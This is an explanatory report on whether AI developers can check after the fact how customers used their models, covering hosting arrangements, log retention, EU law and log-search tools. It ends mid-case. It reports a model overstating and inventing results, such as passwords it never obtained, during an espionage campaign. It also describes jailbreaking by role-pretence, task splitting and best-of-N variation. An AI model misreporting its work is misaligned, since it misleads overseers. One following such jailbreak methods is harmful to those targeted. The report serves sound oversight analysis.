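# Can AI developers verify after the fact how customers used their models?

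## What does it mean to verify use after the fact?

Verifying AI use after the fact means using records and other evidence to find out whether a customer followed the rules for using a model. The model's developer, the company that trained it, sets those rules in a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses and which the customer accepts as part of its contract. Some of these rules bind governments. In February 2026 OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, agreed to supply the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) with AI for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI added that how it deploys the model would let it "independently verify" that nobody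 crosses them.

A developer may not be able to verify how a customer used its model. Unlike a bank, which can look up a transfer because it carried the transfer out, a developer may have a model that runs on somebody else's computers. Even when the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may have kept no records.

### Prevention, detection and later review

A developer can try to prevent a forbidden use, detect it as it happens, or establish afterwards that it took place. Software that does one of these often does little for the others. A model can prevent a use by refusing a request, but nobody can review that request later unless it was stored. A classifier, a program (often a smaller model) that scores text for signs of a given kind of use, can raise an alarm during a conversation, but without the stored text, a reviewer six months later has very little evidence to examine.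 An archive of every conversation supports later review but doesn't prevent forbidden use. OpenAI explains its ability to verify use by citing classifiers that it runs and updates, so its claim is mostly about detection. Classifiers help a later review only if somebody keeps their scores and enough of the surrounding text to judge whether the scores were right.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an AI agent did, both during the work and after it. Collecting evidence is only part of that. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes between monitoring, which produces evidence of what a system is doing, verification, which gives grounds for trusting that evidence, and enforcement, which intervenes in the running system. A customer's own log, handed over on request,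 counts as monitoring but not verification. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated already rely on technology in commercial use, but they count as ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates.

Auditing a customer also differs from auditing a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" to mean outside experts checking developers' claims about safety and security.

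### Four ways a model reaches a customer

What a developer can check depends first on who the host is, meaning who operates the computers that run the model. During the early 2026 dispute over military use of AI, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that nobody could judge whether a developer's red lines were enforceable without knowing which contract structure applied.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model itself, so customers send requests to its servers and it can log them. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Your data*, describes abuse-monitoring logs that may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can opt for zero data retention, under which OpenAI, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and responses after serving the request. OpenAI still has what it calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics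 and billing information. A developer that hosts its own model can also act on what it finds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists such a developer's powers, which include limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, revoking access and withdrawing the model altogether.

Customers can instead buy many of the same models through a cloud service such as Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs. AWS's *Data protection* explains that a developer delivers its model, AWS copies it into accounts that AWS alone operates, and the developer has no access to those accounts, Bedrock's logs, or customers' prompts and answers. Enforcement also shifts to AWS. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may look for breaches of both its own policy and the developer's, email customers to ask how they are using the model, and suspend access if they break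 the terms or don't reply.

A developer can still make demands of the host. Anthropic requires human review of content as a condition of access to its newest Claude models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the review and sends none of the content to Anthropic. AWS keeps no content for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same service.

A customer can also run the model on its own premises. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, distinguishes machines that stay connected to the developer from those on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. The developer can still monitor, update and suspend a model on connected machines, but not on an air-gapped network. For air-gapped networks, the proposal relies instead on licences that lapse after 12 months and on models without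 the abilities that would make misuse worthwhile.

Anthropic has been able to see almost as little of how the Department of War uses its model. The Department uses a version called Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's suit against the Department, a safeguard in Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Department uses the model. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

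Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe use and no way to take the model back. The weights don't record how they are used, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to add software that keeps records. Watermarks and fingerprints may help trace a copy to its source, but this doesn't show what a particular user did with it. Meta's licence for its open models forbade military use, but users allegedly used them for that purpose anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the case as evidence that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

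| Route | Who holds the content log | Who holds the metadata | Who can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, unless zero data retention applies | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud host | Cloud host, if it stores content | Cloud host | Cloud host |
| Customer-run system | Customer | Customer; also the developer if the system stays connected | Customer; also the developer if the system stays connected |
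| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep a log | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep a log | Whoever runs the copy |

Any of these arrangements can also include an integrator, a contractor that builds a model into its own product. US defence contractors, for example, sell products containing Claude to the government. The account that the host sees may then belong to the contractor and cover several end customers.

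### What one request leaves behind

Suppose a hypothetical government agency has a contract that forbids it to track citizens. An analyst there pastes a month of phone records into a program and asks for a summary. The program adds its standing instructions and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the host with a key that identifies the agency's account. The host's software checks the key, records the time and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that hosts use for billing. A classifier may score the prompt. If the model acts as an agent, it can call tools while working on its answer, for instance to search a subscriber database for the name behind a number. The tool's result goes back to the model as input, and the model writes the summary.

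This one request can leave behind:

- the prompt, with the pasted phone records and the program's standing instructions
- the answer
- the tool actions: which tool the model called, with what parameters, and what came back
- the account that sent the request
- the time
- the token count, often with separate figures for input, output and the model's intermediate reasoning
- the classifier's score

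A content log records prompts, answers and tool actions. Metadata is information about the use other than its content, such as the account, time and token count. A classifier score fits neither category neatly, because software derives it from the content but a host can store it without the content.

All four vendors in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) produce token counts for every request, because they bill by them. Practices for logging content vary far more, and some fall between storing the full text and storing nothing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents logging software that can replace the text of each request and response with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. A reviewer cannot recover the text from the hash, but can check whether text obtained later matches it. The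 *Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers of agents also log reasoning traces, including plans that the agent considered and rejected.

None of these records covers what the analyst did next. If the summary went into a list of people to follow, the evidence is in the agency's own systems.

### Five conditions

For a developer to verify use from records like these, five things have to hold:

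1. A record of the use exists.
2. The record is complete: it contains every use and not a selection.
3. The developer, or someone acting for it, can reach the record.
4. The record is genuine, meaning that nobody has altered or invented it.
5. The record shows what the use was for.

Zero data retention leaves no content log, so there is no content to review. With the newest Claude models on Bedrock, the content exists for a limited time, but the developer cannot access it. The risk scores in Claude Gov also exist, but the developer cannot access them.

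One authentic transcript may be enough to show that a violation took place, but to show that none did, a reviewer needs every transcript and some reason to believe the set is complete. Ojewale and colleagues link each log entry to the one before it by a hash, so that a later deletion breaks the chain. This can't reveal a session that ran with logging switched off, because it was never in the chain. Missing sessions can also lead a reviewer to misread the ones that remain. OpenAI observes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions.

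There is serious doubt about whether a record is genuine when the party under review keeps it. Ansari considered hosts that falsify their evidence or lie about which model they are running, and found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a host with the resources of a state. A defence ministry that runs its own copy of a model is a host with those resources.

### Why purpose is the hardest to show

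Even if the first four conditions hold and the developer can read the analyst's whole session, it may not be able to tell a legitimate use from an abusive one. The same summary of a phone record can support a court-approved case against a foreign agent or help someone follow a journalist, and the prompt, tool calls and answer could be identical in both cases. A warrant, a case file or the identity of the phone number's owner would distinguish the two uses, but the session may not include any of these.

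Contract wording can make verification harder. The language OpenAI agreed to with the Department of War forbids "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans inside the United States, and a second clause refers to "deliberate" tracking. A reviewer who found Americans' data in a session would still have to show that somebody meant to track them.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, studied this problem in hospitals. They asked how an auditor could tell whether a physician had used a medical record for treatment, which US health privacy law allows, or for some other purpose. A physician may take the same actions for either purpose, so the auditor can never be sure of the purpose from the actions alone, but can sometimes rule one out. To do this, the auditor models the choices open to the physician, works out which plans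 would best serve treatment, and checks whether the observed action belongs to any of them. In one example, a physician forwards a patient's record to his own private practice, which analyses X-rays. If he sends it before taking the X-ray, the practice has no use for it, so the transfer cannot be for treatment.

That kind of proof helps with some rules more than with others. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish only-for rules, which allow information to be used only for listed purposes, from not-for rules, which forbid a particular purpose. An auditor can prove a violation of an only-for rule by ruling out every listed purpose. Under a not-for rule, ruling out the forbidden purpose clears the customer, but proving a violation is much harder because the auditor has to exclude every innocent explanation. A ban on domestic surveillance is a not-for rule. OpenAI's agreement also invokes Defense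 Department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information, which is closer to an only-for rule. Under those directives, a reviewer could at least ask which purpose was defined and compare the session with it.

Unlike a hospital's access log, a conversation with a model may include the user's reason for a request. If an analyst asks the model to find out where a named reporter sleeps, the request itself makes the purpose fairly clear. But a careful analyst will leave the reason out, so the conversation may not reveal it.

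The volume of use also makes verification difficult. Suppose the invented agency has 1,000,000 sessions with the model each quarter, each a continuous exchange of about 5,000 tokens, and 200 of them break the rule against tracking citizens. That makes 5 billion tokens of text, with roughly two forbidden sessions a day among some 11,000. If the agency uses the developer's own service with ordinary logging, the developer holds records of those 200 sessions for a while, mixed in with 999,800 others, many of which may also concern phone records and look much the same. If the agency buys through a cloud company, either the cloud company has the records or the developer must hope that the agency kept a copy. If the agency runs the model on its own closed network, only the agency has a record, and its officials may not know about the 200 sessions or may have good reason to keep quiet about them.

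## What do developers and cloud hosts record, and for how long?

OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep the text of business customers' requests for a month at most. Suppose a developer hosts the invented agency's model, deletes text after 30 days and begins a review the day after the quarter ends. If the 200 forbidden sessions fell evenly across the quarter, the developer can still read about 67 of them. A month later, it can read only those that a classifier flagged at the time.

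The month is company policy, and it varies with the product, the model, the seller and the customer's contract.

### Developers' own services

Business customers mostly use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. In November 2026, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law required it or where OpenAI reasonably needed them to protect its services or other people. OpenAI kept no such logs for some features, including audio transcription and translation. An agency could therefore have transcribed a month of intercepted calls without leaving an abuse-monitoring log for OpenAI to review, unless the agency then gave the transcripts to a chat model.

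OpenAI also stores some text so that customers can retrieve it later. It keeps saved conversations and uploaded files until the customer deletes them, though customers can also set an expiry date for files. These records might help an investigator, but a customer with something to hide can delete them.

Anthropic commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. But in *API and data retention*, as it stood in December 2026, it says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless 30 days is only an upper limit. Either way, an investigator can't count on finding a two-week-old session with a less capable Claude model.

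When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, the company keeps the text much longer, for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven. A reviewer in the third year may therefore find a score but no text to check whether the classifier was right. Retention also depends on what the classifiers look for. A request to summarise phone records resembles ordinary office work, so it could easily escape a flag and be deleted with the other unflagged text.

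Developers keep records from workplace chat products for longer than records from the API. For example, Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the customer sets a shorter period. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps an activity feed for six years, available through its Compliance API.

Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini API gave a longer retention period of 55 days for prompts, the context sent with them and the answers. On Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, Google logged prompts for abuse review only after automated checks flagged possible abuse. It exempted customers who paid by invoice from this logging, and these tend to include the largest organisations.

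### Stricter rules for the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required text to be kept for at least 30 days when customers use what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the text automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

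Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Each attempt may look harmless to a classifier that evaluates it alone. The same reasoning applies to surveillance. One request to find a phone number's owner means little, but 300 such requests about people who attended the same demonstration would strongly suggest surveillance.

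By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. That log protects customers from Anthropic's own staff, but it holds no information about how a customer used the model.

OpenAI took the opposite course in August 2026 and promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two policies. Both companies accept that they need to examine many requests together, but they disagree about who should hold the text in the meantime.

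### Who gets zero data retention, and what is left

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention. OpenAI may set further requirements, and the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. Approved customers can choose between two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but features that need storage still work. Zero Data Retention also stops OpenAI's main chat interfaces from saving responses, even if the customer's software requests storage. Under either option, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in it.

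Anthropic also approves customers one organisation at a time, and its exemption has a larger gap. Under the ordinary version of zero data retention, which it now calls Legacy ZDR, Anthropic may still keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session. It also keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy.

Both companies have since built systems that look for patterns over time while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI's is Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August 2026 and listed in its documentation by November. The customer stores the conversations on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's software examines related interactions together. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the relevant text to appeal or help with an investigation.

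Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, gives the customer even more control. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, which can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. The systems send flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. The company designed the safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large American banks that must control who sees confidential material.

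This arrangement suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the culprit. It works badly when the customer itself is the suspect. If an agency's leadership has approved the tracking of journalists, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would send the warning to the agency. Anthropic's examples of what the system looks for are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, not domestic surveillance.

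Under a term called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw a model from a particular customer's exemption if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. After notifying the customer in writing, it may store whatever its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. The notice gives the customer a chance to stop before storage begins, and OpenAI still cannot read text from before the notice.

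Suppose a newspaper reports in March that the agency used a model in January to track one of the paper's reporters. If the agency had zero data retention with OpenAI, the company could probably show that the account was active in January and how much it used the model, and it might have a safety alert from that period. It could not tell whether anyone had typed the reporter's name. Investigators can sometimes learn more than this from metadata, as Microsoft did in its 2025 review of the Israeli military's cloud use, but only the agency could supply the conversations.

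### Models bought through Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Cloud companies set their own retention rules. When a customer sends a request to a GPT model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI normally logs the full request. If the customer buys the model through Amazon Bedrock instead, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and uses it for automated checks. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing.

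For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic received customer content from Bedrock. To use Claude Fable 5 there, customers had to accept a setting called provider_data_share, which sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic to be stored for 30 days and possibly reviewed by humans. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported several objections. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's entire value was in being a neutral place between companies and model developers. A German user called the rule a deal breaker, and a healthcare user asked how to lawfully share patient data with a company that had no contract to protect it. Three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the model from all users, citing a US export control directive.

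Fable models have since returned to Bedrock on different terms. In November 2026 AWS kept all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and limited human review by its own staff to flagged traffic. The old setting still exists, but AWS calls it a legacy mode that no longer causes any sharing. Customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. The episode suggests that a developer can sometimes make access to the text a condition of sale, though the customers with the most sensitive work may refuse to buy.

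Microsoft handles records of the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in opposite ways on its cloud, Azure. For OpenAI's models, it states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI and that the models do not interact with any service OpenAI runs. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, which is automated at first. If human review is needed, authorised Microsoft employees retrieve individual requests after a manager approves. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are located there.

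It is unclear how long Microsoft keeps the samples. In September 2024, its privacy page gave a period of up to 30 days for all prompts and generated content. By February 2025 that figure was gone, and a customer asked about the change on Microsoft's forum (Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). The page still gave no period after Microsoft revised it in October 2025. Customers whom Microsoft approves for modified abuse monitoring are exempt from both the storage and the human review, and they can confirm this by checking that the ContentLogging setting is "false". Microsoft has warned that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without human review.

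Claude models on Azure work differently because Anthropic operates the service itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some models run on Azure's computers and some on Anthropic's. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's. Even when a model runs on Azure's computers, Anthropic can review flagged content, and its systems outside Azure receive classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data.

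Google Cloud sells two versions of Claude. In the version Anthropic manages, Anthropic handles the data and applies the same retention policy as on its own API. In the version Google manages, Google handles the data, and any text kept under the 30-day rule stays in Google's environment. Customers can therefore choose whether Anthropic holds their text.

| Product, late 2026 | Content kept for safety review | Who holds it | What the developer receives |
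|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No content |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No content |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Samples after signs of abuse, period not published | Microsoft | No content |
| Claude on Azure's computers | Flagged content | Anthropic, on Azure | Flagged content, classifier scores, identifiers, billing data |
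| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | As on Anthropic's API | Anthropic | As on Anthropic's API |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Covered Models, 30 days | Google | No retained content |

A developer that earns money from each sale must at least learn its sales totals, even where it receives no content. Totals can show that use doubled in a month, but not which customers accounted for the increase unless the cloud company breaks the totals down by customer.

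Monitoring can be even weaker in government regions, which are separate data centres that cloud companies run for public agencies. As of July 2025, Microsoft had not enabled all of its abuse-monitoring features for OpenAI models in Azure Government, its region for US agencies, and it made the customer responsible for putting reasonable measures in place. Microsoft therefore knows less about how agencies use the models than it otherwise would, and OpenAI receives no prompts from either Azure Government or Microsoft's ordinary cloud.

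### The New York Times preservation order

Courts can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and it wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might have required OpenAI to erase.

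The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and restricted access to a small legal and security team. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already stored. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

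The order shows that logs normally deleted after 30 days can be kept much longer when someone has a legal reason to demand them. But it covered only text that still existed on 13 May, and customers with zero data retention had no text to preserve. A lawsuit over an agency's use of a model would probably face the same limit, because organisations that do sensitive work have the strongest reasons to negotiate zero data retention.

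A developer that hosts its own model can suspend the deletion of customer data without a court order. Anthropic may keep API content beyond 30 days if it needs to enforce its usage policy, and OpenAI's terms allow something similar. If a developer hears a credible allegation against a customer, suspending deletion for that account is the most useful thing it can do in the first week.

### European rules on keeping logs

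The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for longer than 30 days. These systems include AI that police use to profile people, AI for border control, and AI that decides who receives public benefits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

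Article 12 doesn't require a full transcript, and it specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. A police department that summarises phone records with a language model could arguably comply by keeping a log of times and events that contains none of the phone records.

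The Act then divides the duty to keep these logs between the provider and the deployer. Each must keep the logs under its own control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, roughly what this report calls a customer. The provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name, and is often an integrator rather than the model's developer. Under Article 25, a customer can also become the provider and take on the provider's duties, for example if an agency uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose that the chatbot's maker never intended.

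None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Until December 2027, how long a European police force keeps its AI logs depends on other laws and its own choices.

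The date makes no difference for military use, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. A European defence ministry that runs a model only for those purposes will have no duty under the Act to keep a log. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

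### Data protection limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows an organisation to hold personal data only for a specified purpose, and in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. It doesn't specify a number of days. A developer that wanted to keep every prompt for five years, in case a customer was later found to have broken the rules, would have to explain why 30 days or six months wasn't enough. That would be difficult, since nearly all the people named in those prompts have nothing to do with any violation. Many of them, such as the owners of the numbers in the analyst's phone records, have never used the model and don't know that the developer holds their data.

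The developer's legal role adds another limit. When it answers requests on a customer's behalf, it usually acts as a processor, so it may handle personal data only on the customer's instructions and must delete or return the data when the service ends. If it decides for itself what to do with the text, for instance by searching old conversations for breaches of its usage policy, it may become a controller and have to show its own legal basis. A contract can prepare for this by describing the safety review in advance, but customers with strict obligations to patients or clients may then refuse to sign, as some Bedrock customers threatened to do in June 2026.

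The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. So a developer has good grounds to keep the records of a customer it is investigating, but much weaker grounds to keep every customer's records.

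### Who is entitled to see the logs

The AI Act gives a developer no right to see logs that a customer holds. Article 21 requires a provider to give national authorities access, on reasoned request, to the logs under its control. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, using data that deployers may supply, but it exempts the sensitive operational data of police and other law enforcement agencies. A developer whose policy forbade surveillance would most want to see the logs of these agencies.

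European police forces have a separate duty to log their use of personal data, and as written, it is more useful for verification than anything in the AI Act. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the counterpart of the GDPR for police and prosecutors, requires automated systems to record when somebody consulted or disclosed personal data. The log must make it possible to establish the justification and, as far as possible, who did it. An officer who looked up a reporter's phone number before pasting it into a model should therefore have left a record that helps explain why. The data protection authority is entitled to request that record, but the model's developer would have to get it from the police force or a court.

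## What can stored conversations show later?

A developer that has kept every conversation still has to find the ones that break its rules. Suppose it hosts the invented agency's model and has stored the full text of all 1,000,000 sessions from the quarter, about 5 billion tokens. Reading it all at an ordinary speed would take one person about 140 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use software to scan the logs first, and people read only a small share.

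### How a developer searches its logs

An investigator with a tip can start with a plain text search. If a newspaper has named the reporter the agency allegedly tracked, the investigator can search the agency's sessions for that name and read the matches. The search will miss any session in which an analyst used only the reporter's phone number.

Without a tip, the developer has to look for breaches that it doesn't yet know about. A full search has five steps, though developers don't always use all of them or keep to this order:

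1. A classifier scores each conversation for signs of a forbidden use.
2. A model writes a short summary of each conversation.
3. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes what each group has in common.
4. Investigators check whether the accounts in a group are linked, for example because they share a payment method.
5. Authorised staff read the original conversations and decide whether they break the rules.

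A classifier mostly finds the kinds of misuse that its makers expected. Grouping can also turn up kinds that nobody expected.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to summarise and group conversations. Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its language, its length and the task the user wanted done. A Claude model writes the task as a short phrase, which for the analyst's session might be "summarise phone records to find frequent contacts".

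Clio then turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings by assigning each one to the nearest of a set number of centres. "Summarise phone records" and "find out who rang this number most" would probably land in the same group, although they share few words.

Next, a model reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and description. A large log can produce thousands of groups, so Clio sorts them under broader headings. An investigator can start with a few dozen headings and work down. Under "data analysis" there might be "analyse phone records", and under that a small group of conversations about people who attended a demonstration.

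Anthropic runs Clio in two ways. For research on how people use Claude, it removes identifying details and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. This filtering could easily hide the agency's 200 forbidden sessions. Even with these protections, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum group size, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In 2024 these investigations covered consumer conversations and some API traffic, but not customers with zero data retention.

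To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured sorting by topic, which is much easier than recognising a breach. Clio could correctly label every conversation about phone records without separating the lawful ones from the forbidden ones.

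A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a run on all the agency's sessions from the quarter would have cost about $490 if they were of similar length.

In real traffic, Clio found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many different accounts. None of the requests broke Anthropic's usage policy by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case.

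Anthropic has since extended this kind of analysis from conversations to accounts and organisations. In 2026 it summarised the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over the previous year, and used the findings to update its classifiers. It has also built tools to detect coordination across large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another search, in which staff looked only at activity associated with adversarial state institutions. In thirty days of that activity, they found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer could narrow its search to the agency in the same way.

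### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and had given it small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), this kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the evidence had been in its logs before anyone looked.

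Anthropic's investigation took ten days. It identified roughly 30 targets and reconstructed what the hackers had Claude do at each stage, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data. Anthropic also estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The requests reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one.

The logs did not reliably show whether the attacks had worked. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Even a complete, unaltered log can contain false statements if the model misreports what it did. The same problem could arise at the agency if a model reported finding a phone's owner when its database search had returned nothing.

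Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report doesn't set out the evidence for this.

### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

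The traffic stood out for its volume, repetitiveness and narrow focus on skills valuable for training. In one typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, a request any business customer might make. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic doesn't say how long each campaign lasted, but it detected MiniMax's while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

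The conversations showed what the accounts were collecting, but Anthropic needed other evidence to identify who was behind the accounts. It used network addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with its public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

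Bans and publicity didn't end the practice. Anthropic later counted more than 151 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba between May and July 2026. When it banned one pool of their accounts, the traffic moved to another.

### Two Russian influence operations

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the investigation began with AI-written social media posts and led to a much larger operation, including a website of copied and misattributed academic work. Some of the confirmation came from researchers who said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

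Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported a second operation, which involved a sham research centre that Russian operators appeared to run in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them using its models to make the campaign material itself.

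Those reports gave OpenAI an unusually broad view of the operation, but people reporting to a boss have reason to exaggerate. The operators claimed, for example, to have used a fake email address in the name of a regional education directorate in May 2026, five months before OpenAI announced the bans. The text could not show whether they had sent anything.

The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their own research rather than AI output, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). An investigator who relied only on the ChatGPT logs would have missed that work.

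### A surveillance platform in Mali

One of Anthropic's 2026 cases closely resembles the agency's. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic found that the platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It could also write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from that feature.

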